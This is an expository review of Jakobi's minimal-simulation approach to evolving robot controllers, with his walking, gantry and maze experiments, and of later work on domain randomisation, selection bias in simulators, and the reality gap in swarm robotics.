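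Jakobi pointed out that because the simulator doesn't have to represent failure accurately, the designer can choose how it behaves in those cases to make fitness rise more smoothly. A controller that almost walks can then score better than one that doesn't walk at all. Under real physics this difference may be lost, since a robot with one badly timed leg may fall over.

However, the designer has to define success carefully. A real robot that generally walks well will sometimes slip or catch a foot, and for a moment it will be in a state that the simulator did not model. Whether it recovers is partly a matter of luck. If the designer expects such events, the behaviour defined in the first step has to include recovering from them, and the simulator has to model enough of the stumble for a recovery to evolve. The simulator therefore has to model more of what happens during failures as the robot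 is required to handle more kinds of trouble.

Jakobi conceded in 1998 that for many robots and behaviours the argument about failure "may not be of any use". It applies only if the designer can predict what physics successful behaviour will involve, and if that physics differs in kind from the physics of other behaviour. Walking met both conditions, because people already know roughly what a good gait looks like, and a good gait avoids the collisions and dragging that make legged robots hard to simulate. Pushing a heavy box across an uneven floor might meet neither. Nobody could say beforehand which way of pushing would work best, and any successful push would involve friction and slipping, which are hard to model.

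## Minimal simulations tested on walking, seeing and remembering robots

Jakobi reported three tests of his method in 1997 and 1998. An eight-legged robot had to walk, the Sussex gantry robot had to tell two shapes apart, and a Khepera had to remember where it had seen a light. The walking robot is the clearest test of his claim that a simulator has to be accurate only for successful behaviour, because its simulator was inaccurate for almost all other behaviour.

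The robot was about 30 cm long. Each leg had one servo motor to swing it forwards and backwards and another to raise and lower it, so a controller had to coordinate sixteen motors. The robot had infrared sensors pointing ahead and to the sides, and bumpers and whiskers at the front. It had to wander around, turn away from objects it detected, and back away from anything it hit.

A conventional simulator of this robot would have been a large project, requiring careful measurements of friction and of each motor's power. Jakobi thought it might be simpler to evolve controllers on the robot itself. In *Cellular Encoding for Interactive Evolutionary Robotics*, Gruau and Quatramaran approached eight-legged walking at Sussex differently, using interactive evolution, in which a person helps to judge the candidates.

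### Four situations instead of a room

Jakobi first divided the task into four responses, one for each situation the robot's sensors could detect. In the table, L and R are the speeds of the robot's left and right sides, and positive values mean forward movement.

| Situation | Simulated sensor readings | Required movement | Score at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing nearby | Infrared 255, touch 0 | Straight ahead | L + R |
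| Object on the left | Left infrared 200 | Turn right on the spot | L − R |
| Object on the right | Right infrared 200 | Turn left on the spot | R − L |
| Collision in front | Touch 1, for one second | Straight back | −L − R |

The program held the robot in each situation for five simulated seconds and added up the score. It therefore didn't need to simulate a room or obstacles, or calculate what an infrared sensor would detect from a given position. The four situations came in random order, and the program did not reset the neural network between them, so a controller had to be able to switch from any movement to any other. The touch signal lasted only one second, but the robot had to keep backing up for all five seconds, which required some short-term memory.

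Real rooms also produce other combinations, such as objects on both sides at once. Jakobi left these out because he expected them to be rare in simple surroundings. A robot in a cramped room might have met them often, and its responses to them would not have been tested during evolution.

### How the simulated legs moved the robot

A command to a servo motor specifies an angle. The motor moves the leg to that angle as fast as it can and holds it there. The simulated legs did the same, at a maximum speed that Jakobi had measured only very roughly.

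To find the speed of one side of the robot, the program took the distance that each leg on that side had just moved horizontally and multiplied it by a number between 0 and 1. The number was larger the lower the leg was. Jakobi's example has four legs on each side, each moving a distance of 0.1. Two are low, with a weight of 0.8, and push the robot forwards. The other two are high, with a weight of 0.2, and swing the opposite way to prepare for their next step. Each low leg therefore adds 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 to the speed of that side, and each high leg subtracts 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The total is

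2 × 0.08 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.12

The other side gives the same result, so the robot moves straight ahead.

This is physically wrong. A leg in the air cannot push a robot in either direction. Adding up the legs on the ground is also wrong, because two feet that each push back by 0.1 without slipping carry the body forward by 0.1, not 0.2. The simulated legs could also drag or push against one another without the complicated effects this would have on a real floor.

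The errors do little harm because the highest-scoring legs press down fully during the push and lift fully during the return. If a controller swings a leg back and forth at half height, the push adds 0.1 × 0.5 to the score and the return subtracts the same amount, so the leg contributes nothing. If the leg is slightly lower during the push than during the return, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, it adds 0.01 per stride. It adds 0.06 with the weights in Jakobi's example, and 0.1 if it presses down and lifts fully.

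Selection thus favours controllers that plant the legs pushing in the right direction and lift the others clear of the ground. The model correctly predicts which way the robot will go when it walks like this. It is wrong about controllers that drag their feet, but these score badly, and small improvements lead away from dragging. The false physics also helps the search by giving clumsy early controllers some credit for lifting their legs a little.

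### What the penalties had to do

The speed calculation treats each leg's contribution as independent, so eight legs that pushed together and then swung back through the air together would cover as much simulated distance per stride as eight legs that took turns. A real robot that walked this way would drop onto its belly at every step.

Two small penalties dealt with this. At each step the program treated the four lowest legs as the ones supporting the robot. If their average position was too high, the belly was touching the ground and the controller lost points. It also lost points if the robot's centre of gravity was outside the polygon formed by those four feet, because the robot was then unstable. A controller could avoid both penalties only by keeping enough legs on the ground, in the right places, while the others swung forward.

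Neither penalty dealt with collisions between legs, and nothing else in the simulated score penalised them, although Jakobi had pointed out that a robot that walks well avoids them. The controllers he transferred evidently had no serious trouble with collisions, perhaps because of the robot's proportions and the gaits that happened to evolve.

### Fourteen hours of evolution

Jakobi fixed the shape of the neural network, basing it closely on one that Gallagher and Beer had used. Each leg had a network of six neurons, two of which set the leg's horizontal and vertical angles. All eight leg networks were copies of a single evolved design, much as Brooks had recommended. Connections between neighbouring and opposite legs coordinated the copies.

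The sensors affected this rhythm indirectly. Every connection inside a leg network had a gate that the sensor neurons could open or close, so an object on one side could change the wiring of the leg networks on that side. The genotype specified 177 numbers: 36 connection weights within a leg network, 12 between networks, 108 for the gates, and 21 for thresholds, time constants and sensor inputs.

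Reliably fit controllers evolved in practically every run, within about 3,500 generations. A run took around 14 hours on a Sun workstation and simulated over 11 weeks of walking, so the simulator ran about 140 times faster than real time. In simulation, a typical controller moved each leg exactly out of step with the one opposite. When an infrared sensor detected something, the legs on the other side of the body reversed their pattern and the robot turned on the spot.

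Jakobi reported that these controllers also worked on the real robot. It walked around, turned away from objects on both sides, and backed away from those it hit. He acknowledged that readers had to take this as a "bald statement of fact". The robot had no sensors to record its leg positions, and he thought still photographs would not show the movement well. The leg patterns he published came from the simulator, though he wrote that the same patterns were clearly recognisable on the robot. He did not say how many real trials he ran or how many failed, so his results support the claim that the robot could do the task but do not show how reliably it did so.

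### Transfer without randomisation

Jakobi added no random variation to the walking simulator. He judged the model close enough to reality for good walking, and expected any differences to make the robot only a little jerkier or quicker. He also argued that the sensor model was too simple to contain anything a controller could wrongly rely on.

The second argument is doubtful by his own definitions. An object always changed the infrared reading from 255 to exactly 200, and a collision always produced a signal for exactly one second. A real infrared reading depends on the object's distance, and a real bumper stays pressed for varying lengths of time. The fixed values look like implementation aspects, which a designer using his method should vary from trial to trial. They may have been harmless because each gate was either open or closed, so a somewhat different reading often left the same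 gates open.

A bug in an early version of the program accidentally provided another test of the method. The bug, which Jérôme Kodjabachian spotted, in effect applied the penalty for instability at random. Controllers evolved with it still performed the task "perfectly satisfactorily" on the real robot.

Because that penalty was useless, only the belly penalty discouraged the robot from lifting too many legs, and it would have let the robot stand on the four legs of one side. Jakobi did not explain why the controllers walked properly anyway. The network's design may have made a stable gait easy to find, or many of the gaits that kept the belly up may also have been stable. Either way, the task was easier than his account of the fitness score suggests, so the successful transfer was a weaker test of the simulator.

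The experiment therefore supports only part of Jakobi's theory. A very crude model of walking was good enough, as he had predicted, but the result did not depend on his claim that variation between trials forces controllers to ignore a simulator's errors.

### A triangle under flashing lights

The design of the gantry experiments depended on variation between trials. Harvey and colleagues had evolved controllers on the real gantry that approached a white triangle and avoided a white rectangle. According to Jakobi, these were about 80 per cent reliable in the right lighting but failed if someone opened the blinds. The Sussex group then hung lamps above the arena that switched on and off at different rates. The old controllers failed completely under these "disco lights", and by 1997 the group had not evolved any on the real robot that could cope with them.

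Jakobi's simulator represented the effect of the lights with three ranges of pixel brightness. Each visual input was the brightness of one pixel in the camera image, and the genotype specified which pixel. A pixel pointing at the black wall gave a reading between 0 and 13, and one pointing at a white shape gave 14 or 15. A pixel pointing at the floor or ceiling could give anything from 0 to 15, so its reading was useless to the controller. Under the real lamps, the exact readings were unpredictable but stayed within these ranges almost all the time.

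At the start of each trial the program chose one of three rules for the readings within each range:

- Every pixel had its own random value, which changed after two seconds on average.
- Every pixel had its own random value, which changed only when the robot turned.
- All pixels in the same range had the same value, which stayed constant for the whole trial.

A controller that relied on flicker would fail in trials with the third rule, and one that relied on steady light would fail in trials with the first.

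The gantry was also unreliable. Its mirror was slightly warped and not quite at the right angle, its drive belts were loose, and it sometimes stopped halfway through a run. Jakobi varied the parts of the simulator that these faults affected instead of modelling the faults themselves. In each trial the program shifted the camera's view vertically by between 1 and 8 degrees, moved the corners of both shapes by up to 5 cm, and changed how quickly the robot sped up and slowed down.

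Each evaluation consisted of eight trials, from four starting positions with the triangle on the left and then on the right. After nearly 6,000 generations, a typical run had produced a controller that scored well in all eight trials. This took about 12 hours of computing, whereas the same evaluations on a real robot would have taken more than three years. The controller turned the robot in a tight clockwise circle, sped up when the square came into view, and drove forward once it saw the triangle.

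Jakobi tested this controller 200 times on the real gantry with the lamps flashing. It reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and in 97 of 100 with it on the left. Of the five failures, one occurred while the gantry rails were being polished and Jakobi's body was blocking the lamps. In another, the robot drove into a wall for no obvious reason. In the other three, it ran out of time after missing the triangle on its first turn.

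This is much better than the 80 per cent achieved by the controllers evolved on the real robot, and the lighting was harder. But those controllers had never been exposed to flashing lights during evolution and used a different type of network, so the comparison does not show that evolving controllers in simulation was better than evolving them on the real robot. Jakobi's figures also come from one controller, so they show that it was reliable but are little evidence of how often other controllers from the same simulator would have been.

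### More than fifty controllers and two strategies

Jakobi and colleagues supplied many more controllers in 1998. They used a rectangle and a triangle with the same height and base width, so the robot could tell them apart only because the triangle narrows towards the top. The robot started from a random position and direction. Lamps could change the brightness of any point in the arena by up to 100 per cent.

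To count as successful, a controller had to reach the triangle in at least 30 successive trials on the real gantry, with the two shapes swapping places at random. This is a demanding standard, since a controller that succeeded 90 per cent of the time would have a 4 per cent chance of 30 successes in a row. Even the 1997 controller, with its 97.5 per cent success rate, would have slightly less than an even chance.

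More than 50 controllers met the standard, which amounts to at least 1,500 successful real trials. This is the best evidence from Sussex that minimal simulation worked repeatedly. However, Jakobi and colleagues did not report how many controllers did well in simulation but fell short on the gantry, so the rate of successful transfer can't be calculated. They wrote that controllers evolved in minimal simulations "work perfectly on the real robot", which suggests that few fell short.

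All successful controllers used one or both of two related strategies. In the first, the robot moved until one of two visual inputs was bright and the other darker. The inputs were positioned so that this happened reliably only when the robot faced the triangle. For example, one input might point low on the wall and the other higher up and slightly to the side. The triangle's wide base can then cover the first while its narrow top misses the second. A rectangle is equally wide at the top and bottom, so it is more likely to cover both.

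The second strategy used two inputs, one directly above the other. As the robot turned towards a triangle, the lower input reached the wide base and became bright noticeably before the upper input reached the sloping side. With a rectangle, both became bright at about the same time because its edge is vertical. A controller could therefore recognise the triangle by the order in which the inputs changed.

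Neither strategy depends on the shapes' exact brightness, so both can work under flashing lights. Many of the controllers also used a few other inputs. Jakobi and colleagues were struck that only two strategies had appeared, even though they had used different networks and different ways of encoding them. The simulator was probably part of the reason. It made exact brightness and everything on the floor and ceiling unreliable, which left controllers little to use except the outlines of the shapes. But the first strategy can also evolve without the simulator, since the fittest triangle-finder evolved on the real gantry in 1994 compared two patches of the image in much the same way.

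### What the randomness cost

Jakobi and colleagues expected evolution in a minimal simulation to need more evaluations than evolution on the robot, because of the extreme noise. The number of extra evaluations depended heavily on the type of network.

| Network | Generations needed for a successful controller |
|---|---|
| Veto network | 6,000 or more |
| Binary network | 6,000 or more |
| GasNet with four gases | 1,000 to 3,000 |
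| GasNet with two gases | Often under 500, at most about 3,000 |

A veto network has separate channels for excitation and inhibition, and any signal on the inhibitory channel silences the receiving neuron. In a binary network, each neuron is either on or off. In GasNets, which were new, some neurons release a simulated gas that spreads to nearby neurons and changes how strongly they respond. The group got the idea from nitric oxide, which has comparable effects in real nervous systems.

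The veto network was the type that Harvey and colleagues had used on the real gantry. Jakobi abandoned it in 1997, concluding that such networks could not achieve the robustness his simulator required. The 1998 results contradict that conclusion, since veto networks eventually succeeded. A run may therefore produce nothing because the search was too short or badly set up, rather than because the designer added too much variation.

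On the real gantry, the same type of network had learned to approach the triangle in about 33 generations, including those spent on the two easier tasks before it. Simulation took at least 6,000 generations, about 180 times as many, though some of the difference arose because the simulated task was harder, not from randomisation. The simulator was still fast enough to make up for the extra generations. In 1997, Jakobi had run 6,000 generations of binary networks in about 12 hours, compared with 36 hours for the run on the real gantry.

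The results for different networks are only suggestive, because Jakobi and colleagues did between 5 and 15 runs for most types, and used a simpler encoding for the veto networks and a slightly different genetic algorithm for the binary ones. The simulator's speed made even this comparison possible.

### Remembering a light in a maze

The Khepera had to drive down a corridor, pass a light on one side, and turn towards that side at a T-shaped junction. The light was no longer visible by then, so the controller had to remember which side it had been on.

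Jakobi simulated the T-shaped maze as two separate corridors. He could do this because a Khepera's infrared sensors have a range of only about 8 cm, so nearly every part of a maze looks to the robot like a long straight corridor. The first corridor had a light in it. When the robot had travelled a set distance, the program turned it through 90 degrees and put it in the middle of the second corridor. There it faced a wall and could go left or right, as at a real junction.

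At the junction, the simulated robot had a solid wall behind it, whereas a real robot has the opening of the corridor it has just left. The program returned high sensor readings for that part of the wall in some trials, low ones in others and random ones in the rest, so that the controller could not rely on them. It also varied the width and length of the corridors, the robot's starting direction, the length of the lit section, the speed of each wheel and the response of the infrared sensors. The simulator consisted of about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers.

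Each evaluation averaged ten trials, with a bonus for the correct turn. Networks of ten neurons solved the task consistently within about 1,000 generations. A run took four hours, while the same trials would have taken more than 17 months in the real world.

Jakobi put one of these networks on a real Khepera and filmed 60 consecutive trials from above, 20 in each of three corridor widths. The robot made the correct turn every time. The narrowest corridor was 11 cm wide and every simulated corridor had been at least 13 cm wide, so a third of the trials were outside the simulated range. With 60 successes in 60 trials, a true success rate below about 95 per cent is unlikely. However, the trials tested only one network, as did the gantry test of the same year.

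### A longer maze in Lisbon

Some fifteen years later, Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen in Lisbon built a 2 by 2 metre maze with two lights and two turns, much like the longer one Jakobi had suggested. In *Automatic synthesis of controllers for real robots based on preprogrammed behaviors*, they used an e-puck, a wheeled robot 7.5 cm across.

Duarte and colleagues' simulator was similar to Jakobi's but not identical. It modelled the maze normally and used recorded readings from real proximity sensors, as Nolfi and Miglino had done. At the start of each trial, it randomly assigned each simulated sensor one of eight sets of readings that the team had recorded from two robots. It added the noise measured during recording, and another 5 per cent of noise to the wheels.

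In 30 runs, networks that directly controlled the wheels solved the maze in an average of 42 per cent of simulated trials, and the best solved it in 88 per cent. Duarte and colleagues tested the five best networks on the robot, with 16 trials each. Overall, the five succeeded in 79 per cent of trials in simulation and 81 per cent on the robot. Two that had scored 88 and 86 per cent in simulation succeeded in every trial on the robot, while another fell from 79 to 56 per cent. With so few trials, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

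These results fit Jakobi's view that a longer sequence makes the task harder but does not complicate the simulator. On average, performance did not drop on the real robot, but most evolutionary runs never produced a good controller. Duarte and colleagues got better results by letting the network choose between three ready-made behaviours: following the wall, turning left and turning right. Their five best controllers averaged 98 per cent in simulation and 95 per cent on the robot.

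In *Structured Composition of Evolved Robotic Controllers*, the same group (Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen) then made the maze part of a rescue task. An e-puck had to find its way out of a room, follow the lights through the maze to another robot, and lead it back. They evolved controllers for the parts of the task separately, then evolved others to switch between them. The complete controller succeeded in more than 90 per cent of trials, both in simulation and with real robots. They also recommended testing each controller on the robot as soon as it had evolved, to find any failure to transfer before it was built into a larger controller.

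### Six legs in Paris

A group in Paris used what it called minimal simulation on a different walking robot. In *Evolution of neural controllers for locomotion and obstacle avoidance*, Filliat, Kodjabachian and Meyer (1999) evolved controllers for a six-legged robot. Each genotype was a small program for growing a neural network, rather than a list of connection weights. The experimenters laid out the space in which the network grew and limited the programs' complexity. The resulting controllers made the robot walk and avoid obstacles, first in simulation and then in reality. *Incremental evolution of neural controllers for navigation in a 6-legged robot* reports the same success.

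This shows that people other than Jakobi could apply the method to another robot and another kind of network. The work was not fully independent of him, though, because by 1998 he was working at the AnimatLab in Paris, and Kodjabachian had found the bug in Jakobi's walking simulator. The Paris group could draw on practical knowledge that a distant laboratory would have had to get from the papers.

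### No control group

None of Jakobi's three experiments compared controllers from the randomised simulator with controllers from the same simulator without randomisation. The Sussex group had already made this kind of comparison in 1995, with three levels of noise.

The gantry simulator would have been ideal for testing whether variation between trials mattered. The researchers could have set every wall pixel to 7 and every shape to 15, kept the mirror and motors the same in every trial, and left everything else unchanged. If controllers evolved this way had failed under the flashing lamps, the lack of variation would have been the cause. At 12 hours a run, ten runs would have taken five days on one workstation. Testing the controllers on a gantry that kept seizing up would probably have taken more of the researchers' attention.

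The controllers evolved on the real gantry had experienced only one kind of lighting, and they failed completely when the lamps started flashing. A simulator with constant brightness would very likely have produced the same weakness. But this evidence is indirect, and it concerns a condition that everyone knew would change. It is weaker evidence on whether variation protects against errors that the designer has not noticed, which is the more ambitious part of Jakobi's claim.

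Seth's comparison of a noisy and a quiet simulator comes closer to the missing experiment, but his quiet simulator had almost no noise of any kind, so the comparison does not separate the effect of variation between trials from that of ordinary sensor noise. Stanton's comparison was properly controlled, but it tested random changes to the network rather than to the simulator, and it did not use a physical robot.

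The lack of a control group makes the walking robot an awkward case for the theory. Its simulator was the only one of Jakobi's three with no added variation, yet by his account its controllers transferred as well as the others. A forgiving task and a well-chosen score were apparently enough for the walking robot. They might also explain some of the success in the Khepera's maze, where the robot could continually correct its course by sensing the walls. They are a less likely explanation on the gantry, where the lamps constantly changed the controller's inputs and a controller that relied on particular brightness values would soon have gone wrong.

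## Which simulator errors randomisation removes

Jakobi argued in words that variation between trials stops evolution from exploiting a simulator's errors. A short calculation makes this argument more precise and shows which errors randomisation does not remove. It starts from an effect that appears whenever someone picks the best of many imperfectly measured candidates.

Suppose each controller has a real score, its average on the real robot, and the simulator gets this slightly wrong:

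simulated score = real score + error

For a controller picked at random, the error may be negative as often as positive. But evolution keeps the controllers with the highest simulated scores, and these tend to have large positive errors.

The effect is easiest to see when N controllers are all equally good in reality, because the winner is then the one with the largest positive error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the winner's simulated score exceeds its real score by about 0.13 on average for N = 100, 0.16 for N = 1,000 and 0.22 for N = 100,000. A long run can therefore overrate its winner by more than four times the standard deviation.

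These figures illustrate the mechanism but do not predict the inflation in any particular experiment, because they leave out several factors. Real controllers differ in ability, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If real scores vary as much as the errors do, half of the lead is genuine on average, and the inflation for N = 1,000 falls from 0.16 to about 0.11. Evolved controllers are also related, and close relatives tend to have similar errors, so 100,000 of them amount to fewer than 100,000 independent draws. On the other hand, later generations descend from the winners and can exploit the same errors further, and a good exploit may raise the score far more than a normal distribution would suggest.

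### Shared and redrawn error

A fitness evaluation usually averages several trials, which reduces only some of the error. Part of a controller's error is redrawn in each trial, such as the luck of the starting position. The rest is shared by all its trials, because the simulator is wrong in the same way every time. If s is the standard deviation of the shared part, r that of the redrawn part and m the number of trials, the average has an error with standard deviation

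√(s² + r²/m)

With s = 0.03 and r = 0.04, this is 0.05 for a single trial and about 0.032 for 16 trials. A million trials would only bring it down to 0.03.

Randomising the simulator between trials turns error shared by all trials into error redrawn for each one. A controller that needs a fast wheel benefits in every trial if the simulated wheel is always too fast. Redrawing the wheel's speed limits that benefit to some of the trials, which lowers the controller's average score. The table gives the winner's expected inflation with the same standard deviations, and the last column assumes that randomisation has converted all of the shared error.

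| Controllers compared | One trial each | 16 trials each | 16 trials each, all error redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 100,000 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Randomisation and repeated trials work only in combination, so with one trial per controller the conversion would leave the total error in this calculation at 0.05.

Noise that changes from moment to moment can still contain an error that is the same in every trial. The 1995 light seeker relied on the strength of the noise, which did not vary between trials. A badly chosen range has a similar effect. If the simulated wheel speed varies from 2 to 10 per cent too fast, evolution will favour controllers suited to a fast wheel, because no trial uses the correct speed.

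A wrong base set is also a shared error. If a real wall has a shiny patch that the designer did not allow for, no simulated trial contains it, however much noise the designer adds to everything else. This restates in statistical terms the objection that the designer has to know what matters.

*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, describes a 2018 case in which randomising a four-legged robot's simulated physics was not enough for transfer. The researchers first had to improve their model of the robot's motors and then randomised only what was still uncertain.

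### What the extra variation costs

Redrawing a simulator error for each trial, instead of keeping it the same in all of them, makes each trial a less reliable guide to a controller's ability. Carvalho and Nolfi (2022) measured this loss of reliability in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*. They evolved neural networks for five simulated robots that had to hop, run or walk, and varied each robot's starting posture and the effect of its motor commands.

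In every generation they evaluated the whole population twice and compared the two rankings. Without variation the rankings would be identical. If the scores were pure luck, a controller's position would shift by about a third of the length of the ranking on average. Carvalho and Nolfi therefore defined the signal in the scores as

(0.333 − average shift) / 0.333

which is 100 per cent when the rankings agree and about zero when they are unrelated.

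With the larger of two amounts of variation in starting posture, the signal was 25 per cent for the one-legged hopper and only 3 per cent for the humanoid. Evolution still produced effective movement in four of the five robots, which suggests that it tolerates very noisy scores. The humanoid did not learn to walk until the spread of starting postures was reduced from 0.1 to 0.03 radians, after which it succeeded in most runs.

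Carvalho and Nolfi compared 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 trials per controller. They let runs with more trials last proportionally longer, so ten trials took ten times as much computing as one. More trials significantly improved performance for the hopper, the four-legged ant and the humanoid, but made no significant difference for the half-cheetah. Performance got worse for the two-legged walker, even though the extra trials did not reduce the number of controllers evaluated.

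They suggested that averaging over many trials favours mediocre but reliable controllers, whereas an occasional lucky score keeps a promising but inconsistent one in the population. Jakobi wanted evolution to favour reliable controllers, but this result indicates that it can do so too early. Some averaging also happens across generations, since a successful controller's descendants undergo new trials. This may be why a single trial was often enough, although by the calculation above randomisation has no benefit with only one trial.

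The robots also coped much better with random changes to their motor commands than with changes to their starting posture. Carvalho and Nolfi explained that a disturbance during movement develops slowly, so a controller can learn to correct it. With one scoring formula, robots evolved with strong motor noise did better even when the noise was weak, because evolution was less likely to settle on standing still, which earned a bonus for not falling over. Seth had similarly found that noise steered evolution away from bouncing between walls.

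Carvalho and Nolfi tested none of these controllers on physical robots, so their experiments measure how much variation hinders evolution but not how much it helps transfer.

### Simulation optimisation bias

Machine-learning researchers later worked out a more general version of the selection effect. They use the term domain randomisation for training a controller in simulators whose parameters, such as masses and friction, are redrawn at random. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, considered a training program that draws n such simulators and finds the controller with the best average score across them. They defined the *simulation optimisation bias* as

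E[best average score on the n simulators] − best possible average score on all simulators

where E is the average over many random draws of n simulators.

This bias is never negative. Whichever simulators the program draws, the controller it picks scores at least as well on them as the controller that is best across all possible simulators. So the average winning score is at least as high as that best controller's average score across all simulators. It is usually higher, because the program picks the winner for its score on the particular simulators drawn.

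Muratore and colleagues illustrated this with a person about to be shot straight up by a catapult on either Mars or Venus. The person does not know which planet it is, can adjust only the catapult's spring, and wants to fly as low as possible on average. A sample of past launches will rarely contain the two planets in their true proportions, so the best setting for the sample will lean towards the planet that came up too often. With 30 launches, the bias was still about 0.9 metres. It shrinks as the sample grows, because one controller then has to suit more simulators at once.

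They used this to decide when to stop training. Their program trains a candidate controller on one set of simulators, then trains several rivals on fresh sets and compares the candidate with each rival on the rival's own set. If the candidate loses by too much, the program starts again with more simulators.

Muratore and colleagues also ran the kind of comparison missing from Jakobi's experiments, using two real machines. One tilts a plate to keep a ball in the middle, and the other moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Controllers trained in a single simulator solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. Most controllers trained with randomised parameters succeeded.

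Every controller had sensor noise during training, so ordinary noise does not explain the difference. The training procedures differed in other ways, and the tests covered only 40 trials per controller with the ball and 10 with the pole. But this is more direct evidence for variation between trials than anything from the 1990s.

All the controllers lost more performance with the pole than with the ball. Muratore and colleagues attributed this to effects missing from the simulator, such as wear in a plastic gear. Drawing more simulators from the same set cannot correct an error that all of them share. The researchers acknowledged that their method assumes the real system lies within the range of simulators, and that nobody can guarantee this.

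### If the real world is one of the simulators

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, made the same assumption and asked how well randomisation could work without any real trials. In their model, one of M simulators behaves exactly like the real world, but the designer doesn't know which. Training finds the controller with the highest average score when each trial uses a simulator picked at random. They measured how much lower this controller scores in the real world than the best possible controller would.

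Part of their proof goes as follows. Suppose some controller loses at most C points, compared with the best possible score, in each of the M simulators. Its average loss is then at most C. The controller with the best average score cannot have a larger average loss, so its losses across all M simulators add up to at most MC. No loss is negative, so it loses at most MC points in any one simulator, including the one that matches reality.

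It remains to show that a controller with a small C exists. Chen and colleagues constructed one that uses its memory. It tries things out, works out which simulator it is probably in, and acts accordingly. For a trial of H steps, the resulting limit on the loss is proportional to

D√(M³H log(MH))

where D measures how long it can take to get from one situation to another. Apart from the logarithm, making a trial four times as long doubles the total loss and so halves the loss per step. If the simulators are easy to tell apart, the loss grows even more slowly, roughly with the cube of the logarithm of H.

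These results apply to the randomised base set but not to Jakobi's implementation aspects. A controller that detects a fast left wheel and compensates is doing what Chen and colleagues want, because the real wheel has a speed it can detect. A controller that switches shortcuts according to a made-up sensor reading would also do well in their model, but only because they assume that reality matches one of the simulators.

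Very wide variation is not automatically safer. When there are infinitely many possible simulators, as with continuous quantities like friction, Chen and colleagues' guarantee requires some of them to be close to reality, and it weakens as the share of such simulators shrinks. If a simulator has ten independent settings and each has to be in the right fifth of its range, only about one random simulator in ten million will get all ten right.

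Another condition is that the robot can get from any situation to any other. Without it, the loss can reach its maximum, because a robot that drives off a table while working out which simulator it is in can't get back on.

Theorists have continued to assume that the real world is in the set of randomised simulators, as in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025). *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) contrasts this case with structural mismatch, in which the training simulator cannot represent the real system at all.

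Even a tiny mismatch between simulator and reality can matter if the task has a strict limit. *SPiDR* (2025), a paper on safe transfer, constructs a case in which the controller that scores best across the simulators breaks a safety limit in the real system, even though every simulator can be made arbitrarily close to reality.

### Evolving for too long

Mauro Birattari's group in Brussels compared the reality gap to overfitting, in which a program learns the peculiarities of its training examples and then does worse on new ones. If the comparison holds, evolving a controller for longer should eventually make it better in simulation and worse in reality. In *Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software* (2016), Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues looked for this pattern in a swarm of 20 e-pucks.

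The 20 robots had four minutes to gather on one of two black circles. The score was the fraction of the swarm on the circle with more robots at the end. All the robots ran the same small neural network. A simple evolutionary method called EvoStick set its 50 parameters, testing 100 networks per generation in ten simulated trials each. Birattari and colleagues did 30 runs of 256 generations. They took the best network from each run after 4, 16, 64 and 256 generations and tested each network once in simulation and once on the real swarm.

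Between generations 64 and 256, the last three-quarters of the evolution, the average simulated score rose while the average real score fell. Both changes were statistically significant. The group called this *overdesign* and pointed out that they had studied only one task and one method.

Selection among independent normal errors would not produce this fall in the real score. It would make the simulated score rise faster than the real one, but the real score would at worst stay the same. In the later generations, the changes that raised the simulated score may have lowered the real one, or a few controllers with very large errors may have replaced better ones.

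### Testing in a second simulator

Controllers can perform worse simply because the test conditions differ from the simulator they evolved in. Ligot and Birattari showed this in *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap* by evolving controllers in one simulator and testing them in another that was no more complex, which they called a *pseudo-reality*. Performance dropped, and it dropped again when they repeated the test with many simulators sampled around the original one. These results challenge the common explanation that performance drops because reality is more complicated than the simulator.

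A second simulator might therefore reveal failures before anyone uses a robot. Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, tested this with 1,021 controllers that had already run on real e-pucks in seven earlier studies. They compared each controller's real score with predictions from the original simulator, from one hand-picked alternative, and from a randomly chosen alternative. They measured error as the squared difference between the predicted and real scores, divided by the square of the real score.

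| Simulator used for the prediction | Median error | Better of two controllers identified |
|---|---|---|
| The one used for design | 1.0 | 47 per cent |
| Hand-picked alternative | 0.26 | 54 per cent |
| Random alternative | 0.41 | 51 per cent |

An error of 1.0 means that the prediction was off by as much as the real score. For evolved neural networks alone, the design simulator's median error was almost 26, so its predictions were typically off by about five times the real score. For controllers written by people, the median error was 0.08.

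The ranking errors are a bigger problem for evolution, which depends on rankings. Given two controllers, the design simulator ranked the better one higher slightly less than half the time. Many of these pairs were close in ability, but even when the two controllers came from different kinds of design method, the simulator was right only 51 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the hand-picked alternative.

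Ligot and Birattari tested whether the alternative simulator was more accurate by designing 80 new controllers, half in each simulator, and running them all on real robots. Changing the simulator made little difference to either design method's losses. EvoStick's controllers lost 81 per cent of their simulated score if they came from the original simulator and 86 per cent if they came from the alternative. The losses for Chocolate, a method that assembles controllers from ready-made behaviours, were 29 and 25 per cent.

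The alternative simulator gave better predictions because its errors had played no part in choosing the controllers. It served the same purpose as separate test data in machine learning. But it could not reveal errors that both simulators shared, and its median error for neural networks was still 1.0. Ligot and Birattari had picked it because it imitated performance drops seen on real robots, so an arbitrary second simulator may do less well.

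### Nine ways of evolving a swarm

The same group then tested whether better evolutionary methods would help. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) compared nine methods, from the basic EvoStick to advanced ones that adapt their search as they go or evolve the neural network's structure. Each method produced ten controllers for each of five swarm tasks, with 200,000 simulation runs per controller. The simulator used data from real robots, added noise, and randomised the starting conditions.

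In simulation, all nine methods did far better than a random walk and about as well as Chocolate. On 20 real robots, they did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than the random walk. The small differences between the nine methods also disappeared, so any advantage the advanced methods gained from better search did not transfer to the robots.

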